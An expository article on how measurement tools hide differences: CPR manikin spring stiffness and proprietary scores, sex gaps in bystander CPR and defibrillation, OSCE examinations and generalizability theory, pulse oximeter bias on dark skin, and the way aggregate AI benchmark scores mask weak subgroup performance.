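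The paper also gives the springs' stiffness in newtons per metre, a misprint for newtons per millimetre. The standard spring needs 50 kg of force, or about 490 newtons, to move 50 mm, so its stiffness is 490 ÷ 50 = 9.8 newtons per millimetre. At 9.8 newtons per metre, a 50-gram weight would compress it by 50 mm. The error doesn't affect the measured depths.

### The same compressions, different scores

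Changing the manikin's spring changes what a learner does and may also change how the manikin scores the same performance. These effects are hard to separate in experiments with people, because nobody repeats a compression exactly.

In *Association of Chest Compression Depth, Rate, and Spring Resistance*, Metličar, Lauridsen and colleagues (2026) replaced the learner with a mechanical compression device, the kind ambulance crews use on patients, fixed over a new Resusci Anne. They set it to nine depths, from 20 to 60 mm, and nine rates, from 80 to 120 compressions a minute. They ran every combination for two minutes on each of the three springs, making 243 runs in total.

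The manikin's software scored each run from 0% to 100%, based on several aspects of performance, including depth, rate and whether the chest springs back fully between compressions. Laerdal calls anyone who scores at least 75% an "Advanced CPR Performer", but has not published the exact formula for the score.

Metličar and colleagues compared the scores with the guidelines, which recommend 50 to 60 mm and 100 to 120 compressions a minute. Three of the depths and five of the rates met these limits, so 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 runs were compliant. All 45 scored at least 75%. But so did 59 of the other 198 runs:

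| | Score of 75% or more | Score below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Within the guidelines | 45 | 0 |
| Outside the guidelines | 59 | 139 |

Only 45 of the 104 high-scoring runs (43.3%) met the guidelines. Raising the pass mark to 80% increased this share only to half. A high score therefore left considerable doubt about whether the compressions met the guidelines, although a low score was good evidence that something was wrong.

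The 43.3% does not apply directly to a class of students, because it depends on the mix of runs, and the researchers spread theirs evenly across good and bad settings. If most students in a class already press at about the right depth and rate, a larger share of the high scorers will be compliant. Many of the 59 runs were also near misses. None was shallower than 40 mm, and most runs at 45 mm scored over 80%. Missing the guideline depth by 5 mm may do a patient little harm. Metličar and colleagues cite a study in which survival was highest at 45 to 50 mm.

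The spring also affected scores. At identical settings, scores on different springs differed by up to 18 percentage points. The differences were largest for borderline compressions, at 45 mm and the slowest rates, where they could decide whether someone passes. At 55 and 60 mm, no two springs differed by more than 4 points.

The experiment does not establish the cause of this difference. The springs may have affected the sensors or the way the chest rebounded, but the researchers could not trace the cause because the formula was secret. They did not measure the machine's movement independently, so it may not have reached exactly the same depth on each spring. They also used a single manikin and made one run at each setting, so a fault specific to that manikin or random variation between runs could account for some of the difference.

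A similar uncertainty affects the depths that Thurlow and colleagues recorded with their manikin's sensors. If a stiffer spring made the sensors read too low, part of the overall fall in depth would be measurement error. But that error would lower the men's and women's readings alike, so it could hardly explain the growing gap between them.

Metličar and colleagues recommend reporting depth, rate and recoil separately, with the combined score as a supplement at most. An instructor could then see that a student who scored 90% was pressing 5 mm too shallowly. They also ask researchers to state which spring they used, because two groups of students with the same average score may have trained on chests of different stiffness.

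## Whether uniform manikins harm real patients

A hard spring makes many learners' compressions shallower. The larger worry among critics of uniform manikins is that some patients die because people who trained only on lean, white, flat-chested figures hesitate to treat other bodies or treat them less well.

How uniform manikins may harm patients depends on the patient's body. Stokes-Parish and Szabo (2024), in *Women are less likely to receive CPR than men*, write that breasts do not change CPR technique and that the barriers to giving women CPR are cultural. If so, a manikin with breasts would mainly teach learners to act without delay. A large or stiff chest takes more effort to compress, so the concern there is technique. Most of the research on patients compares women with men.

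### Do bystanders help women less?

Studies of ambulance registries differ on whether women are less likely than men to receive bystander CPR. *Females are less likely to receive bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Munot, Bray and colleagues, 2023) found a clear gap in New South Wales among 4,491 arrests that a bystander had witnessed. *Sex differences in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Oving, Blom and Tan, 2020) found a smaller gap in the Netherlands, as did *Gender effect in survival after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* in South Korea. *Underuse of bystander defibrillation on females during out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Todd, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap in New Zealand. A Japanese study, *Sex- and Age-Based Disparities in Public Access Defibrillation*, found that women received CPR more often than men.

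| Registry | Arrests included | Women given CPR | Men given CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Witnessed by a bystander | 64.6% | 73.7% |
| Netherlands | Treated by ambulance crews | 67.9% | 72.7% |
| South Korea | 94,160 arrests in a national registry | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| New Zealand | Presumed heart problem, resuscitation attempted | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Japan | Witnessed by a bystander | 54.1% | 49.2% |

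These raw percentages compare groups that differ in age and in where they collapsed. *Association between bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation initiation and patient's sex* (Catalisano, Ippolito and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that adjusted for such differences. Twelve of them, covering 430,974 arrests, reported on bystander CPR, and most found no significant difference between the sexes. The results varied so much that the researchers did not combine them into one estimate, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

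Some of the disagreement may come from mixing different situations. Catalisano and colleagues noticed that studies of public places more often found women at a disadvantage, while the trend in private homes was the opposite. In the Japanese figures, the difference also depended on age. Women of reproductive age received CPR less often than men of the same age (53.5% against 56.8%), as did women in the next age group. Older women received it more often than older men (56.1% against 48.1%), and there were enough older people to reverse the overall result. This pattern would fit a reluctance to touch younger women's chests, although a registry does not record motives.

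#### Defibrillation

The evidence of a gap is firmer for automated external defibrillators (AEDs), portable devices that analyse the heart's rhythm and deliver a shock if a shock can correct it. Across six studies, Catalisano and colleagues found that the odds of a bystander applying the pads were 0.79 times as high for women as for men (margin of error 0.66 to 0.94). They rated the certainty of this result as moderate.

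In New Zealand, bystanders delivered a shock to 1.9% of women and 5.4% of men. Much of that difference is related to patients' heart rhythms and where they collapsed. About 49% of the men had a rhythm that a shock could correct, compared with 30% of the women. Men were also more than twice as likely to collapse in public, where the odds of a bystander shock were about ten times those at home. When Todd and colleagues looked only at patients with a correctable rhythm and adjusted for place, age and other factors, women's odds of receiving a bystander shock were 0.83 times men's. The margin of error ran from 0.59 to 1.15, so the remaining gap could be large or absent.

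The adjusted figure is more relevant for judging manikins, because a different manikin can't change where people collapse. But Todd and colleagues caution against treating it as the true figure, since a woman who collapses at home still goes without a shock.

Results from Ireland also depend on the setting. *Bystander defibrillation for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in Ireland* found that, overall, women were less likely than men to receive a shock. But in witnessed arrests in towns and cities, away from home and outside the Covid period, women's odds of receiving one were almost twice men's.

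### Explanations other than manikins

Where people collapsed explains part of the gap in CPR between women and men in New South Wales. About 85% of the women collapsed at home, compared with 71% of the men, and patients of both sexes were less likely to receive CPR at home than elsewhere. If the same share of women as men had collapsed at home, and CPR rates for each sex in each place had stayed the same, the gap would have been about 6 percentage points instead of 9.

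Another part comes from failure to recognise the arrest. Emergency call-takers recognised 91.6% of cardiac arrests in men who collapsed in public, but only 84.6% of those in women. Munot and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about 44% of the association between sex and bystander CPR. Once call-takers recognise an arrest, they talk callers through compressions. A manikin with breasts would do little to fix this unless the class also taught learners to recognise an arrest in a woman.

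Stokes-Parish and Szabo also list fear of being accused of sexual harassment, a belief that women are frail, and discomfort about touching breasts. In the Chinese survey *Factors analysis of lower probability of receiving bystander CPR in females*, 56% of men and 44% of women agreed that they would hesitate to give CPR to someone of the opposite sex. Fewer men (30%) than women (43%) disagreed that removing a woman's clothing for CPR is embarrassing or offensive. These answers describe what people expect to feel, and people may act differently in an emergency.

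Some of the embarrassment comes from the mistaken belief that rescuers must always remove a bra to use an AED, which a class could correct. The pads need bare skin, but rescuers can often make room for them by moving the bra, according to the *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness*.

Many potential rescuers have never used a manikin. In a pilot survey of attitudes to giving women CPR, reported by Medical Xpress (2018), almost three in ten respondents had received CPR training. Any hesitation among the rest did not come from practising on a flat-chested manikin.

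Varied manikins might reduce hesitation even if uniform ones don't cause it. Training can reduce a fear it did not cause, as swimming lessons help people who were already afraid of water. Separate evidence is therefore needed on whether uniform manikins cause hesitation and whether varied ones would reduce it.

### Do fewer women survive?

In South Korea, 5.2% of women and 9.1% of men survived to leave hospital. But the women were on average eight years older, and they were less than half as likely as the men to have a rhythm that a shock could correct. Either difference would lower women's survival even if bystanders treated men and women alike.

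The adjusted results from New South Wales fit the critics' account less well. Women there received less bystander CPR, yet they had higher odds than men of reaching hospital with a heartbeat. Their odds of leaving hospital alive were 0.96 times men's, with a margin of error from 0.77 to 1.19. Some women may still have died because they received less CPR, and other advantages could have offset those deaths in the overall figures.

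Worse CPR could also harm some groups of patients even if bystanders attempted it equally often on everyone. The American College of Cardiology's *Race and Sex Differences in Bystander CPR for Cardiac Arrest* (2024) summarises an analysis in which bystander CPR was less strongly associated with survival for women than for men, and for Black patients than for white patients. The summary suggests that CPR may need to become equally effective for everyone, as well as more common. Shallower or later compressions would produce this pattern, but so would differences in the causes of the arrests, and registries seldom record how deeply bystanders pressed.

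### What happens on a different manikin

*Diversity of CPR manikins for basic life support education* reviewed 11 experiments involving 976 people. Six concerned the manikin's sex. In one, researchers randomly assigned 69 lay people to resuscitate a simulator dressed as either a man or a woman. The rescuers removed more clothing from the man, and male rescuers were especially reluctant to undress the woman. But more rescuers put their hands in the right place, between the breasts, on the woman than on the man, where hand positions spread towards the nipples.

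Other experiments in the review found no difference between the sexes in whether people began CPR, whether they used an AED or how soon they gave a shock. But Stokes-Parish and Szabo cite research in which players of an online game were less likely to give a woman CPR or defibrillation, although the game involved no touching. Of two studies of compression quality, one found that rescuers let the chest rise fully between compressions more often on a female manikin than on a male one, and the other found that they did so less often.

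The largest differences come from *Female anatomical manikins in basic life support training*, a study of 80 nursing students in Spain who used torsos with and without breasts:

| | Torso with breasts | Flat-chested torso |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Correct hand placement | 57.5% | 97.5% |
| Correct use of the AED | 31.3% | 98.8% |
| Time to place the pads | 55 seconds | 45.4 seconds |

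The hand-placement result is the opposite of that in the 69-person experiment. The Spanish study had a single group and no random assignment, so the order of the tests or the students' unfamiliarity with the torso could explain part of the difference. Even so, the fall in correct AED use from 99% to 31% is hard to dismiss, and suggests that success on a flat chest can poorly predict how the same student would manage on another body.

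Researchers need a flat-chested comparison before they attribute a misplaced defibrillator pad to breasts. In *Impact of secondary anterior-posterior defibrillator pad placement on chest compression interruptions*, a manikin study that was not about patients' sex, Dutch ambulance teams got the position right for none of the pads beside the breastbone and only 11% of those on the side of the chest. *Effect of patient clothing removal with scissors on time to defibrillation* also found that students placed pads with low accuracy, whether or not they cut the clothing off.

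The results are more consistent for heavy bodies. Compressions were shallower, as already described, and participants in one experiment also reported more pain and fatigue when they worked on an obese manikin. In another experiment, a device intended to help with such patients did not improve compressions overall. The obstacle is physical, so it would remain even if every rescuer were willing.

Only one of the 11 experiments used a darker-skinned manikin. It let health professionals choose between a standard manikin and a Black one. Participants who identified as Black thought it was important that manikins represent them and that this would improve engagement with training. This could bring more people into classes, which would be a benefit in itself. But the experiment did not measure whether participants treated Black patients differently afterwards.

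#### Does training on a varied manikin carry over?

To find out whether training on a female manikin changes later behaviour, researchers have to train one group on a female manikin and another on a standard one, then test both groups on the same bodies. One study in the review reported that people who trained on a female manikin felt more comfortable giving women CPR.

*Evaluating CPR Breast Attachment Impact on EMT Training* (Sharma, Geogy and Roach, 2026) describes a randomised trial with students training as emergency medical technicians (EMTs). The control group used flat-chested manikins, and the other group used manikins with a breast attachment called ReviveHer. In surveys before and after the two-day course, students who used the attachment reported a significant increase in willingness to give CPR to people with breasts, and less fear of being accused of harassment.

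They also became more willing to give CPR to people without breasts, in public and in private. If the attachment worked by making breasts familiar, it should have had little effect on willingness to treat these patients. Perhaps it prompted a discussion that made students more confident in general, or the groups differed by chance. The published abstract gives the significance levels but not the number of students or the size of the changes.

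The students reported all of these outcomes themselves. *The effects of laryngeal mask airway passage simulation training*, a randomised trial of a different skill, warns against using self-ratings in place of watching people perform. A stronger trial of the attachment would have given both groups an unannounced simulated emergency some months later and timed how long they took to begin.

### The case for one simple manikin

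Lind's trial with Norwegian pupils showed that a single manikin design can teach ventilation, and recent work also favours simple equipment. *Low-Fidelity Simulation Training for Basic Life Support Competency Among Nurses*, a narrative review, considers basic manikins better than elaborate ones for teaching basic life support, partly because they are easy to handle and carry, though it notes a lack of direct comparisons. *Suitability of a Low-Fidelity and Low-Cost Simulator for Teaching Basic Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that nursing students who used a cheap simulator with sound feedback did about as well as those who used other models.

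This research supports simple manikins, but they do not all have to be the same. A basic torso can have breasts or a stiffer spring and still be easy to carry.

The better argument is that the money could be spent on other things, such as feedback devices or teaching people to recognise a cardiac arrest. *Do laypersons need App-linked real-time feedback devices for effective resuscitation?* tested four devices that give rescuers real-time feedback, using data from 40 lay people. With one device, the average compression depth was 54 mm, which is within the recommended range, and about 79% of compressions were deep enough without being too deep. Correct depth matters for every patient. Teaching people to recognise an arrest might help even more, since in New South Wales the odds of bystander CPR were 0.15 times as high when the call-taker had not identified the arrest as when they had.

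#### Constant and varied practice

Defenders of the standard manikin can also argue that beginners should master one chest before they meet others. Psychologists have studied a similar choice in simpler skills. In a well-known 1978 experiment, Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth had children practise tossing beanbags at a target. Some always practised at the distance used in the final test. Others practised only at a shorter and a longer distance, and they did better in the test.

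A common explanation is that varied practice teaches a general relationship between force and distance that learners can apply to new cases, while constant practice teaches one particular throw. Later experiments have given this idea mixed support. Variation can make performance worse during practice, so an instructor who judges by results at the end of the class may wrongly conclude that the variation isn't working.

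The idea applies most directly to stiffness. A student who practises on three springs has to relate effort to depth, and might then adjust better to a fourth chest. The experiments with different springs tested how people perform on each one, not whether practising on all three improves later performance. Breasts do not alter the force required, so practising on manikins with breasts would have to help by getting learners used to undressing a woman and finding the right place for hands and pads.

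Starting with one manikin and adding others later would fit both arguments. But it requires a second stage of training, and many lay people take only one class, so the standard manikin may be the only body they ever practise on.

### Evidence from patients

*Diversity of CPR manikins for basic life support education* (Veigl and colleagues) reports that the effect of varied manikins on survival is unknown. Its survey of training organisations found that this lack of evidence is one of the barriers to buying varied manikins.

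Evidence on adapting courses to the learner is similarly thin. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) reviews the research behind national and regional guidelines, including the European ones on basic life support by Smyth, van Goor and colleagues (2025). One of its reviews, *Tailored Basic Life Support Training for Specific Layperson Populations* (Schnaubelt, Veigl and colleagues, 2024), found eight studies of courses designed for particular groups. Most were on learners with a disability such as blindness or deafness, and none compared the special course with a standard one.

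A trial that measured survival would have to be very large. New Zealand's registry yielded 9,377 eligible arrests in five years in a population of 5.1 million, or about one a year for every 2,700 people. If each arrest had one potential rescuer, and newly trained people were no more likely than anyone else to be there, fewer than four of every 10,000 trainees would face an arrest in a year, and only about one of those patients would be a woman. Researchers would probably have to assign whole regions to different manikins and follow them for years. Testing how trainees respond to an unexpected simulated emergency would be far cheaper, but researchers would then have to infer the effect on survival.

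The best-supported part of the critics' account so far is that some bodies make resuscitation harder. The most consistent evidence for this comes from heavy manikins and stiff springs. There is also moderately good evidence that bystanders apply AED pads to women less often than to men, while women receive CPR less often only in some places and age groups. The link between these gaps and the manikins is an inference. A training organisation replacing worn-out manikins has reason to choose a more varied set, but it can't yet expect a measurable number of extra survivors.

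## Standardised cases and real patients in clinical examinations

For much of the twentieth century, medical examiners had to work with whichever patients were on the ward. At one UK medical school, each final-year student took a "long case", which meant questioning and examining a patient for 40 minutes and then presenting the findings to two examiners. Students also took "short cases", in which examiners led them from one patient to another to look for physical signs and suggest diagnoses. Students did not all see the same patients, so their marks depended partly on luck.

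The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and colleagues described in 1975, was an answer to this problem. Candidates rotate through short stations, each with a fixed time and a mark sheet. They may question a standardised patient about chest pain at one station and insert a line into a plastic arm at the next. An OSCE gives every candidate the same cases and also increases the number each candidate sees. Research on clinical examinations suggests that the number of cases can matter more than whether every candidate gets the same ones.

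### What scripted patients leave out

When UK schools adopted OSCEs, most replaced real patients with standardised ones. The school described above moved to an OSCE in the early 2000s but kept some real patients, and researchers there studied its 2017–18 final examination. The 253 students went through 16 eight-minute stations. Six stations used real patients, about 80 in all, who had no script or rehearsal. Each real patient saw up to about eight students, so students at the same station met different people. The researchers observed the examination for 32 hours and conducted 17 interviews.

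They illustrate the difference with two scenes pieced together from their notes and interviews. A standardised patient with a headache names one spot when the student asks where it hurts. She waits for the student to ask whether the pain spreads before saying that it does, because the mark sheet has a separate mark for that question. A real patient might mention her head and neck together, in her own words. Real patients also volunteered details that did not fit the mark sheet, and one surprised a student by not knowing their own medicines.

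Students had met many of the standardised patients before and knew how they would tell their stories. Students said they talked more naturally with real patients and thought less about their next question. Examiners felt they were watching ordinary consultations. But some students complained that their patient had not mentioned something that another student's patient had, and staff recalled students becoming visibly frustrated.

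The standardised patients were also a narrow group. Most were over 60 and white, and many were retired. The real patients came from more varied backgrounds because hospital specialists had asked them to take part.

This variety took a lot of work. In the later planning meetings, staff spent about five times as long on the stations with real patients as on the others. They rewrote mark sheets to reward a sensible line of questioning instead of a list of set questions. Some patients also recovered, got worse or failed to turn up, so the school arranged for 33% to 50% more patients than it needed.

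The researchers taught and examined at the school and favoured using real patients. Their observations and interviews are good evidence of how the stations felt to the people involved. They did not report whether marks from the real-patient stations predicted students' later performance as doctors any better, which is what an examination board would most want to know.

Other students have noticed a gap between examinations and work. *Linking assessment to real life practice* compares an OSCE with workplace assessments and quotes a student who remembered to ask certain safety questions in the OSCE but forgot them with real people. Even so, many students thought the OSCE cases resembled those they met at work.

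#### People and manikins

Manikins remove more of the conversation than standardised patients do. *Simulated patients versus manikins in acute-care scenarios* (2016) describes a pilot study with two teams, each made up of a senior nurse, a support worker and a medical student acting as the clinician. Researchers staged a chest pain scenario and an acute breathlessness scenario, using both a simulated patient and a high-fidelity manikin for each. They analysed recordings of what the staff said and how they touched the patient.

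Staff interacted far more with the person playing the patient than with the manikin, and were much more likely to touch the manikin without asking permission. The researchers judged that behaviour towards the simulated patient was closer to real practice, although they recorded no real emergencies for comparison. The study included only two teams, too few to estimate the size of the difference. Even so, an examiner who marks consent and courtesy at a manikin station may be penalising candidates for behaviour they would not show towards a person.

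### Case specificity

Even a completely lifelike simulated patient is only one case. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched doctors think aloud while working through simulated cases, to find the reasoning process that makes someone an expert diagnostician. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, they found that doctors form a few hypotheses early on and then gather information to test them. Medical students used the same method, though the experts' hypotheses were better.

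The researchers also found that a doctor's performance on one case only weakly predicted the same doctor's performance on another. In their 1978 results, correlations between cases were typically about 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction. At a correlation of 0.3, scores on one case account for only 0.3² = 9% of the variation in scores on the other.

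This pattern is called case specificity. *Clinical Reasoning* describes it as the most reproducible result in research on the subject, from the earliest studies to the present.

In 1990, Cees van der Vleuten and David Swanson reviewed large studies of examinations with standardised patients. They found that inconsistent examiners and differences in how actors played the same role added relatively little error, though critics had worried about both. The main problem was that candidates' performance varied from station to station, and they concluded that an examination needed at least three or four hours of testing to give even minimally dependable scores.

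*Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* describes a test of practising anaesthetists in simulated emergencies that were as realistic as current techniques allowed. Their performance still depended heavily on the scenario.

#### Disputes over the cause

One explanation is that doctors know more about some diseases than others. On this view, there is little or no general skill of solving clinical problems, and a test on heart failure mostly measures knowledge of heart failure. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* reports that the evaluation specialist Christine McGuire complained in 1985 that her colleagues were still pursuing the "chimera" of a general skill, even though repeated studies had failed to find it.

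*Clinical Reasoning* also reports little consistency in doctors' performance on two cases with the same diagnosis, which suggests that knowledge of the disease is not the whole explanation. Something about the particular patient or setting may matter too, such as the order in which symptoms come up or an unusual way of describing them.

Chance may also help explain why scores on different cases correlate weakly. A short case yields only a few marks, so one slip can change the score considerably, and two unreliable scores cannot correlate strongly. In 2006 Geoffrey Norman and colleagues reanalysed a Canadian licensing examination and found that performance varied more between questions about the same case than between cases. If that holds elsewhere, much of what researchers call case specificity may be inconsistency from one question to the next, and asking more questions about each case would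 reduce it.

Some skills may also carry over between cases better than others. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* compares the problems that failing students had with three standardised patients, who presented with a vague complaint, pain after an operation and a headache. Seven of 14 kinds of interviewing problem were more common in some cases than in others, while problems with physical examination and professionalism were about equally common across the cases. However, the comparison was of how often each problem occurred in each case, not whether the same students repeated it, so it is only indirect evidence about individuals. Baig, Violato and Crutcher (2009), in *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians*, described the earlier evidence on communication as equivocal.

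These disputes matter more to teachers than to examiners. A teacher needs to know whether a student who did badly lacks knowledge or was unlucky, but an examiner who wants a dependable score has to test the student more than once either way.

### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and early 1970s to work out how much testing is enough. It splits the variation in scores into its sources. For an examination in which every candidate takes every case, each score is a sum of four parts:

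score = overall mean + person effect + case effect + person-by-case effect

The person effect is how much better or worse a candidate is than others across all the cases that might have come up. The case effect is how easy or hard a case is for everyone. The person-by-case effect is whatever remains, such as a candidate's unusually good performance on the headache case. It is an interaction, like the one between students and manikin springs. If each candidate takes each case only once, this part also includes random error, because one attempt is not enough to tell a real strength from luck.

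Researchers estimate the variance of each part, which is a measure of how widely it is spread. They can then calculate the reliability of an examination:

reliability = person variance / (person variance + person-by-case variance / number of cases)

Reliability is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in candidates' average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. It is also the expected correlation between their scores on two examinations of the same length with different cases.

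The person-by-case variance is divided by the number of cases because good and bad luck tend to cancel out across cases. A candidate who knows a lot about headaches gains a large advantage if the only case is a headache, but a small one if it is one case in twenty. Case variance does not appear in the formula because a hard case that everyone takes does not change the gaps between candidates.

Suppose that the person variance is 1 and the person-by-case variance is 6. With a single case, the reliability is:

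1 / (1 + 6/1) = 0.14

With ten cases, reliability is 1 / (1 + 6/10) = 0.63, and with twenty-four it is 1 / (1 + 6/24) = 0.80, a level examiners often want for important decisions.

These variances are invented but realistic. A reliability of 0.14 for one case means that scores on two cases correlate at 0.14, which is within the range Elstein and colleagues found. Twenty-four stations of eight minutes each would take just over three hours, close to van der Vleuten and Swanson's minimum.

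#### Same cases or more cases

The theory can also estimate how much an examination loses when candidates meet different patients, as they did in the old long cases. Now the difficulty of the case does affect the gaps between candidates, so the case variance has to be added to the error:

reliability = person variance / (person variance + (case variance + person-by-case variance) / number of cases)

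If the case variance in the same example is 2, the results are:

| Number of cases | Everyone takes the same cases | Each candidate takes different cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

With ten cases, standardising them raises the reliability from 0.56 to 0.63. Using twenty-four unstandardised cases instead raises it to 0.75. The long case was therefore unreliable mainly because it was a single case, and giving every student the same one would have helped only a little. Standardisation would help more if cases differed more in difficulty.

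Researchers have also applied generalizability theory to AI benchmarks, with models in place of candidates.

### More cases or more lifelike ones

An examination board with a limited budget may have to choose between one elaborate simulation and several plain ones. Suppose the elaborate case halves the person-by-case variance, from 6 to 3. Its reliability would be 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Two plain cases would have the same reliability, 1 / (1 + 6/2) = 0.25, and ten would reach 0.63. There is no particular reason to expect realism to reduce this variance, because doctors differ in what they know about real diseases and a lifelike case may reproduce those differences.

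Realism still matters, because a reliable test can measure the wrong thing. Twenty-four scripted cases might consistently rank students by how well they have learned to work through a mark sheet. Adding more scripted cases would make that ranking more consistent, but no better at predicting who will look after patients well. The UK school included real patients in its OSCE to try to solve this problem. The researchers suggested using standardised patients for junior students, ideally with scripts that real patients had helped to write, and including some real patients in final examinations.

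The cases also need to cover the range of situations the score is meant to apply to. The formula treats them as a random sample from a larger population, but examiners often choose them for convenience. *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* points out that a heart simulator can reproduce only a fixed set of abnormalities, a much narrower range than doctors meet in practice. Testing students on more of those abnormalities would show more reliably how well they handle that set, but not how they would handle a disease outside it.

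The same experiments show the danger of judging a teaching method on few cases. Researchers told learners to combine their first impressions with deliberate analysis. This seemed to help learners with intermediate experience diagnose common heart defects, but made them worse at diagnosing the rarest one. Someone who tested only one defect could have concluded that the advice helped or that it did harm, depending on the defect. Earlier studies of how people read electrocardiograms had used 14 to 20 cases to reduce this problem.

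### Pulse oximeters: real people who were too alike

Using real people does not guarantee variety either. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and compares how much of each the blood absorbs. Doctors use the estimate, a percentage called oxygen saturation, to decide who needs oxygen or a hospital bed.

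Manufacturers test oximeters on healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers compare the oximeter's readings with measurements from arterial blood. Electronic simulators can check a device's alarms or its pulse rate, but *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, notes that simulators are unsuitable for testing the accuracy of oxygen readings.

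Oximeters were originally developed using real volunteers, but most of them had light skin. The current international standard requires testing on only ten people and has no rule about skin tone. In 2013 the FDA recommended including at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. A company testing ten people could follow this advice with eight light-skinned volunteers.

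Many companies may not have done even that. In a study reported by Sleep Review, Kadija Ferryman and colleagues searched 767 summaries of oximeters that the FDA had cleared for sale. Of the summaries from before the 2013 advice, 4.1% mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 25% of those from 2016 onwards. A summary can leave out details of the test, so these figures are only a rough guide to who the volunteers were.

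#### Error rates

The most serious error is occult hypoxaemia, in which the oximeter gives a reassuring reading while the patient's blood oxygen is dangerously low. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 studies of 207,464 hospital patients. The table compares its results with those from three groups of US patients, two of adults and one of children. The children's figures come from *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*.

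| Occult hypoxaemia as a share of | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, combined studies | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| Paired readings, combined studies | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Readings of 92–96%, University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Readings of 92–96%, intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 17.0% | 6.2% |
| Paired readings, hospitalised children | 9.6% | 5.8% |

The studies defined the error slightly differently, and the rates varied widely between hospitals, but the direction of the gap was much more consistent. When Parr and colleagues compared patients within each study, the error was 1.67 times as common among Black patients as among white patients (margin of error 1.47 to 1.90). They found weaker evidence that Black patients whose low oxygen went undetected received poorer treatment than white patients in the same position.

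These studies used race as a stand-in for skin tone, which varies a great deal within any racial group. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly with a light-sensing instrument. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had given to Covid patients for use at home. The 903 participants were in intensive care, where poor circulation may make readings less accurate than at home.

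For the same blood oxygen, the devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. Even a gap this small matters, because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true blood oxygen was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on patients with dark skin, depending on the device, and in 1.2% to 26.9% on patients with light skin. The devices gave fewer false alarms on dark skin, because readings that run high are less likely to suggest a problem that isn't there.

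#### A single score that missed the difference

Martin and colleagues found that the score used to approve oximeters barely registered this difference. The score is the root mean square error, which combines the average error (bias) with the random scatter of the readings:

error score = √(bias² + scatter²)

A small bias can have little effect on the error score and still cause many more missed cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scatter is 3 percentage points for everyone, and that the bias is zero on light skin and 1 point on dark skin. The error scores are then √(0 + 9) = 3.0 and √(1 + 9) = 3.2. But if the true saturation is 92% and the errors follow a bell-shaped curve, the oximeter will read above 94% about 25% of the time on light skin and 37% of the time on dark skin. Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers would not reveal this difference if the manufacturer reported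 only the error score. The manufacturer would also have to report the bias, or the rate of missed cases, for each skin tone.

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* describes tests of 34 oximeters on groups of at least 24 people, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. Twenty-eight devices met the error limit in the current international standard, and 22 met the FDA's stricter limit from 2013. Only 21 passed the criteria expected in the next version of the standard, which include a limit on how much a device's bias may differ between skin tones.

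#### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's January 2025 draft would make the test group much larger and more varied. It recommends at least 150 volunteers and 3,000 paired readings. At least a quarter of the volunteers should come from each of three skin-tone bands, so a group of 150 would include at least 38 people in the darkest band. Each band should also be at least 40% male and 40% female. The draft recommends limits on both overall error and differences in bias.

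Martin and colleagues doubt that the limits are strict enough. Across roughly the range of skin tones in their study, the draft would allow a difference in bias of 1.5 percentage points, which is as large as the worst they found. They suggest tighter limits because doctors and patients act on fixed thresholds.

In October 2026 the guidance was still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made finishing it a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Until it is final, the 2013 advice to include two dark-skinned volunteers, or 15% of the group, remains in place.

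## How AI capability scores hide differences between patients, groups and wordings

The error score for pulse oximeters barely rose when a device missed many more cases of low oxygen in patients with dark skin. An AI benchmark's aggregate score can change just as little when a model's weakness affects only a small share of the items.

### How much a small subgroup moves the score

Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 medical questions contains 950 about adults and 50 about children. A model answers 94% of the adult questions correctly and 60% of the children's questions:

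score = (950 × 0.94 + 50 × 0.60) / 1,000 = (893 + 30) / 1,000 = 92.3%

A model that did equally well on both kinds of question would score 94%, so getting two in five of the children's questions wrong lowers this model's score by only 1.7 points, to 92.3%. On a leaderboard, it would rank above a model that answered 92% of both kinds correctly, although the lower-ranked model would be much better for a children's hospital.

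Reporting the children's questions separately would expose the weakness, but 50 items give only a rough estimate of its size. If the items are a random sample of the questions that might come up, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. For an accuracy of 60% on 50 items, the margin is about 14 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 370 items. If children's questions remained 5% of the benchmark, the whole set would have to grow to about 7,400. Writing 320 more children's questions would be much cheaper, although the evaluators would then have to reweight the overall score.

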